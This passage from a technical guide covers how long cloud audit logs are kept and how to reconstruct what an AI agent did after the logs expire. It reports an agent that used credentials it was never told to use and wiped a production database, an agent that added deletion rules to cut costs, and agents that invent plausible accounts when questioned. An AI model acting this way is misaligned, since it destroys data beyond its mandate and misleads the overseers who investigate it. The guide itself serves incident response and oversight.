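### Shorter periods for content, and fewer people with access

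Different kinds of records don't need the same retention period. NARA's schedule already lets US government agencies destroy full copies of network traffic after 72 hours, but they must keep event logs, which record who connected to what, for 30 months, about 300 times as long. Agencies may keep either for longer if they have a business reason.

A company could do something similar with agents by keeping audit entries for three years and full transcripts for a few months. Once a transcript expired, though, the company would know which account removed the contract clause but not what instruction led to the edit.

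As a compromise, the company could keep the transcript's instructions, times and list of tool calls for as long as it keeps the audit log, and delete file contents and command output sooner. It would still need to remove passwords and other secrets from the part it keeps, since people sometimes type them into instructions and agents can include them in commands.

Replacing each transcript with an AI-written summary is riskier. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in August 2026 to help agencies follow the new memorandum. CISA treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record, and wants agencies to preserve its link to the original. A summary might also leave out a command that did damage, because nobody knew about the damage when the summary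 was written.

The federal rules also limit access to logs. Under the old rule, only people with a job-related need could view log files, and agencies had to record and review who viewed them. At the highest level of the new rule, staff get access only when they need it, and deleting old logs takes two approvals. The second approval could stop an agent from deleting an archive to save money.

Restricting access to records makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't satisfy a law that requires deletion or keep the records out of a lawsuit. Only a shorter retention period does either, so it makes sense to keep the most sensitive content for the shortest time.

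### Is an old log useless once the backups have expired?

A log can't bring back a deleted file, and the options for restoring one often expire before the log does. The table compares some common recovery periods, as of 2025, with how long audit records are kept by default. Companies should check the current periods, and many pay for longer backups.

| What the agent deleted | Built-in recovery period | Default record of the deletion |
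|---|---|---|
| Files in SharePoint | 93 days in the recycle bin | 180 days or 1 year |
| A database server in AWS's RDS | Up to 35 days for automated backups | 90 days |
| A database in Azure SQL | 7 days, unless the customer extends it | 90 days |
| Files in Google Cloud Storage | 7 days, unless the customer changes it | None |

If an agent deletes a SharePoint folder and nobody notices until day 120, the company can still find out who did it but can no longer restore the folder from the recycle bin. If the company had to choose between keeping backups longer and keeping logs longer, the backups would often be more useful.

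But the objection applies only to lost content. If an agent gave a former contractor access to payroll files, there is nothing to restore, and the company needs to know what changed so that it can reverse it. A log entry could help with that long after every backup had expired, especially if it recorded the earlier setting.

A log can also help a company find a good copy of damaged data. Organizations often replace old backups with new ones. For example, Washington Headquarters Services' *OSW Records Disposition Schedules* (2026), a set of rules for US defense records, allows staff to destroy certain backup files once a later backup replaces them. If an agent corrupted a document before the latest backup, that backup contains the same error. The company can use the date of the edit in the audit log to work out how far back to look for a good copy, perhaps in a yearly archive or an email to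 a customer.

The log also records what else the agent changed, such as the second rule in the invoice example, which had not yet deleted any contracts.

What the company does next also depends on whether it knows what deleted the files. The company may have to replace credentials and notify customers if an intruder did it. If its own agent did, it may only need to correct an instruction or remove a permission, then check other agents with the same setup. Without the record, the company might spend money on the wrong fix, and the agent could repeat the mistake.

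Finally, audit records can help establish who should pay for damage. Suppose a client discovers that its drawings were deleted a year ago and can't be restored, and it suspects a contractor's agent. An audit entry showing that the contractor's account deleted them would support a claim for the cost of redoing the work. If the entry showed that one of the client's own employees was responsible, it could protect the contractor.

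An old log is much less useful when the company retired the agent long ago, has reviewed everything it touched and has no dispute with anyone over the loss. The company can then reasonably let those entries expire on schedule, if no law requires it to keep them.

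## What can be done when the window is closing or has closed?

A company can copy an audit entry until it expires, even if it never set up an export. After that, the company has to rely on other traces, such as earlier file versions, bills and the agent's transcript. These often show what changed and roughly when, but many don't show who changed it.

### Day 80 of a 90-day window

Suppose an agent deletes a server in AWS and the company, which has no trail, notices 80 days later. The entry for the deletion will last another ten days. Entries for the agent's earlier work will expire sooner.

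The company should create a trail at once, because the agent may still be making changes. But a trail copies nothing from before it started, so someone also has to copy the existing entries:

1. Find and save the entry for the deletion, which may take only one search.
2. Save everything else the same identity did, starting with the oldest entries.
3. Copy the rest of the log, again starting with the oldest.

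The copies should go somewhere the agent can't access. Whoever makes them should also record the account, region, dates and filter used. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether a missing entry never existed or just fell outside the search.

### AWS: 42 hours for 15 million events

The simplest method is to download the event history from AWS's console. According to AWS, each file holds up to 200,000 events, and the console offers more files when a download reaches that limit. The account in the earlier cost example records about 15 million management events in 90 days, which would fill about 75 files if they were all in one region.

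A program can fetch the same events through an interface called LookupEvents. AWS's *LookupEvents* gives a maximum of 50 events per request and two requests per second for each account and region. At full speed, copying the example account would take

15,000,000 ÷ (50 × 2) = 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours.

A company with several accounts or regions can copy the logs from all of them at the same time, because each has its own limit. However, searches by any other program in the same account and region count toward the same limit.

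The order matters because AWS lists the newest events first. Each response also contains the token needed to request the next page, so a program copying the log in one sequence has to wait for every response. If each response took four seconds, the whole copy would take 14 days. Starting with the newest events, the program would reach the record of the server's deletion after about 12 days, two days too late.

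The program can avoid this by setting start and end times so that it fetches the oldest days first. It would then reach the deletion in a day and a half, even at the slower speed. Running eight sequences at once, each for a different period, would bring the total time back to about 42 hours.

A LookupEvents filter separates requests that only read settings from those that change something. If 90% of the events were reads, the program could save the records of all the changes in about four hours. It could then fetch the reads, which may show what the agent looked at before it deleted the server.

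### Google Cloud: at least an hour per copy

Google Cloud keeps management events for 400 days, so a customer still has plenty of time to save one on day 80. It keeps Data Access and Policy Denied entries for only 30 days, so saving one on day 20 is urgent.

Google Cloud has a command that copies stored entries to files in Cloud Storage. According to Google Cloud, every copy takes at least an hour, and the command can't copy expired entries. A project can run only one copy at a time, so it can complete at most 24 a day. For a few entries, it is faster to search for them and save the results.

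Several things can stop a copy from working:

- **Permissions.** The person running it needs the Logging Admin role, which few employees may have.
- **Encryption.** The command can't copy from a log bucket that uses the customer's own encryption keys.
- **Expired credentials.** A very long copy can outlast the login that started it, so Google Cloud recommends splitting large copies by date.
- **Locked files.** If the copy has to retry a file that write-once storage already protects, Cloud Storage may reject the second attempt. The company can avoid this by copying to an unlocked bucket and locking the files afterwards.

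The company may also be able to save the entries in a project's _Default bucket by lengthening the bucket's retention period. Google Cloud seems to apply a new period to entries already stored there, since lengthening a period soon after someone shortened it brings back the hidden entries. Making a copy is still safer, because an agent or administrator could shorten the period again.

Loading the saved entries back into a log bucket can fail without an obvious error. Google Cloud accepts entries with old dates, but a log bucket doesn't store any that are older than its retention period. If an investigator loads 80-day-old entries into a new log bucket with the default 30-day period, the bucket won't store any of them. The company should lengthen the bucket's retention period before loading the entries, and keep the original files.

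### Microsoft 365: exports that leave records out

When Microsoft 365 audit records are 170 days into their 180-day retention period, upgrading the license doesn't extend how long they are kept, so the company has to export them before they expire.

With Audit (Standard), a customer can export up to 50,000 records from one search in the Purview portal. Microsoft has published three different limits for Audit (Premium): 100,000 in April 2026, 1,000,000 in its export instructions in May, and 500,000 in *Search the audit log*. If a search finds more records than the limit, the exported file leaves some out. Keeping every search below 50,000 records is therefore safest, even with Premium.

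The company in the earlier cost example generates about 5 million records a month, so an export of 50,000 records would cover about seven hours. Exporting all 180 days would take at least 600 searches. A search for one agent's account could cover a much longer period. If the agent generated 2,000 records a day, each export would cover 25 days.

Companies can also fetch records with PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, which returns up to 5,000 records at a time and 50,000 per search. Microsoft's *Use a PowerShell script to search the audit log* includes a script that searches a long period in short slices. If a search returns 50,000 records, others are probably missing, and the article advises splitting the period and searching again.

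Older scripts may now miss records without warning. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Search-UnifiedAuditLog Updated to Make Large Searches Easier to Manage* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft changed the ResultCount field from the total number of matching records to a running count. Microsoft's sample script uses this field to determine when it has finished a slice. Unless Microsoft has updated the script, it could stop after the first 5,000 records and report success.

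A new field, moreRecordsAvailable, helps check whether a search has returned every record. If it is still true for the last record, the search has missed some. The number of records returned is a less reliable check because it can include duplicates. In a test by Office 365 for IT Pros, a search returned 54,127 records, but only 48,541 were unique.

For larger volumes, Microsoft offers the AuditLog Query API, which runs searches in the background. As of May 2026, it was not yet stable enough for general release. Practical 365's *Taking a Deeper Look into the AuditLog Query API* describes a search that returned 415,406 records, for which the Purview portal showed only 172,951. The article also says similar searches can take from four to 40 minutes.

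At 400,000 records per search, the example company would need 75 searches, which would take between five and 50 hours. An administrator can run ten searches at once, but only one of them can be unfiltered. To use all ten, the company would have to divide the work by user or service as well as by date.

Continuous export through the Management Activity API can't recover old records. According to Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API reference*, the first records can take up to 12 hours to arrive after a customer subscribes. If someone stops the subscription and later restarts it, the API won't return records from the gap. Those records may still be in Purview's audit log, where the customer can search for them before they expire.

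### Checking that the record has really gone

A search can return nothing even when the records still exist. Microsoft Purview's search form covers only the last seven days unless the investigator changes the dates. Administrators with restricted access also see only records from users in certain parts of the organization. Only unrestricted administrators can see records from non-user identities, so a restricted administrator who searched for an agent's service account would find nothing and could wrongly conclude that the records had expired.

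The security team may also have a copy. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that many organizations send their audit records to Microsoft Sentinel or Splunk, which are tools for storing and searching logs. The person investigating a missing folder might not know the company uses such a tool, or might not have access to it.

An expired record may also survive in the results of an earlier search. Purview keeps completed searches and their results for 30 days, so a search run on day 175 might still contain a record that expired on day 180. It is unclear whether the results always outlast the records, so anyone who finds a relevant search should download its results immediately.

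It is also unclear whether a provider's support staff can ever recover an expired log entry. AWS's staff did find a database backup that the owner of DataTalks.Club couldn't see, but that was customer data, not an audit record. A support request takes little effort, so a company should make one and continue collecting other evidence while it waits.

### What else can show a change

The table lists evidence that may remain after the audit entry has expired. Some retention periods depend on the company's settings, so an investigator should check them early and stop any automatic deletion.

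| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in a security tool | The original audit entry | The tool may not collect every type of record | The tool's own retention period |
| Earlier versions of a file | What changed and when | May not name the account | Until a person or rule deletes them |
| Two backups | That a change happened between them | Doesn't show who made it | Up to 35 days for automated RDS backups, often longer for a company's own |
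| Database system tables | How the data disappeared | Normal use can erase the signs | Until the database updates them |
| Bills | When a resource began or stopped costing money | Misses changes that cost nothing | As long as the company or provider keeps them |
| Last-used date of a permission | When an account last used it | Doesn't show earlier uses | Until the next use, or until the provider stops tracking it |
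| Code history | The exact change, its date and its listed author | Misses changes made outside the code | Normally as long as the project |
| Agent transcript | The command and the agent's stated reason | Someone could have edited or deleted it | Often 30 days |

Backups are most useful for narrowing down a date. If a copy of a folder's permissions from 1 June doesn't include a former contractor but one from 1 July does, the contractor must have gained access in June. The company can then look for a transcript, email or support ticket from that month instead of searching the whole year.

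If an engineer logs in with the agent's account to see what it can do, the login may overwrite the last-used date that the investigation needs. The engineer should save last-used dates before testing anything.

Code history is the strongest of these sources when the company manages its cloud through code, as many do with Terraform. A commit shows the old setting beside the new one, and it usually lasts for years. But the listed author may be the employee whose computer the agent was using. If the change isn't in the history, it was probably made directly in the cloud account.

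Asking the agent what happened is much less useful. Wisp warns that an agent questioned after an incident will construct a plausible story, and recommends reading the transcript of what it actually ran. The agent can't remember the old session unless it still has that transcript.

### How Wisp reconstructed its wiped database

Wisp's investigation shows how to explain a loss when the cloud provider's audit log contains nothing useful. The team started with the Postgres database and worked backwards to the agent.

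It first counted the rows in each important table. The user table held only the returning users' new accounts, so none of the original user records had survived.

The team then had to find out whether a command had deleted the rows or had removed the tables and built new ones. Both leave an empty table, but Postgres's own records differ:

- **A missing table.** Prisma normally keeps a table listing the changes it has made to the database's structure. That table had gone, and deleting rows from other tables would not have removed it.
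- **No row estimates.** Postgres stores an estimate of the number of rows in each table and sets it to −1 when the table is new. All the important tables showed −1.
- **Almost no deletions.** Postgres also counts the rows deleted from each table. These counts were near zero, although a mass deletion would have made them large.
- **A surviving group of tables.** Another program managed a separate part of the database, which still contained months of data. Only the parts managed by Prisma were empty.

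The first three signs showed that something had rebuilt the tables, and the fourth suggested that a Prisma command had done it. None could show whether a person or an agent had run the command.

The team next looked for how such a command could have reached the production database. It found a temporary copy of the company's code on a developer's computer. A settings file in that copy contained owner-level credentials for the database, left over from an earlier debugging session. Nobody had told the agent to use these credentials, but it was working in that folder and picked them up automatically.

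Before blaming the agent, the team checked the automated system that updates the production database. That system used only two Prisma commands, neither of which wipes data. After a successful update, the table that was missing would still have been there.

Finally, the team searched nearly 2,000 Claude Code transcripts for destructive Prisma commands. One matching session had run in the temporary folder, and its transcript was last modified around the time of the incident. The transcript contained the command that wiped the database, and the first new user record appeared 72 seconds after that command ran.

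The match between the two times matters because neither source was enough alone. The user record showed that the database was already empty, but not why. The transcript was an ordinary file on a developer's computer, which a person or agent could have edited, although Wisp calls it immutable. The transcript is much harder to dismiss when a separate record in the database matches its timing to within about a minute.

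### The same investigation three months later

Most of this evidence was temporary. The next table estimates what would remain if nobody had looked for three months.

| Evidence | After three months |
|---|---|
| Row estimates of −1 | Probably gone for tables in use, because Postgres replaces them when it gathers statistics |
| Near-zero deletion counts | Harder to interpret after months of ordinary deletions |
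| Missing Prisma table | Possibly recreated by a later update |
| Surviving group of tables | Probably still there |
| Settings file with credentials | Possibly deleted with the temporary folder |
| Claude Code transcript | Gone after 30 days under the default setting |
| First new user record | Still there unless someone deleted the account |

The team could still have worked out that the database was empty by 14:33:51 UTC, when the first new user record appeared. It might also have suspected Prisma, because of the tables that survived. But without the transcript, which Wisp says survived by luck, it would have had little chance of showing that an agent ran the command or that the agent believed it was only reading data.

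Restoring a backup over the damaged database can destroy some of the same evidence within minutes, because it replaces the tables whose row estimates and deletion counts might explain the loss. The company should save those figures first, or restore the backup to a new database and keep the damaged one. Wisp's first checks are short queries, so saving their results need not delay the recovery much.

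### Tracing the invoice rule without its log entry

The engineer in the earlier invoice example could use the same approach on 3 July, five weeks after AWS deleted the log entry for the lifecycle rule. The engineer can see the rule but doesn't know who added it or when.

The storage bill can only narrow the date the rule was added to a range of two months. If the company adds a similar amount of invoice data each day, the amount stored would grow through March and April, then level off once the rule began deleting files 60 days after they were added. A 60-day rule would have produced this pattern whether it was added on 1 March or 29 April.

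A transcript could settle the question. If the agent was Codex, which sets no age limit on its transcripts by default, the engineer could search them for the command that sets lifecycle rules. A match might show the date, the account and the instruction to cut costs, and could also lead the engineer to the second rule on the contracts bucket.

Without a transcript, the engineer can look for similar damage instead of the culprit. Lifecycle rules stay visible in a bucket's settings while they are active, so the engineer can list the rules on every bucket and ask each owner whether they are correct. This would reveal the rule on the contracts bucket in time, even if the company never found out who added it. An intruder might have added it, so the company should also replace the credentials of every account that could have set the rule.
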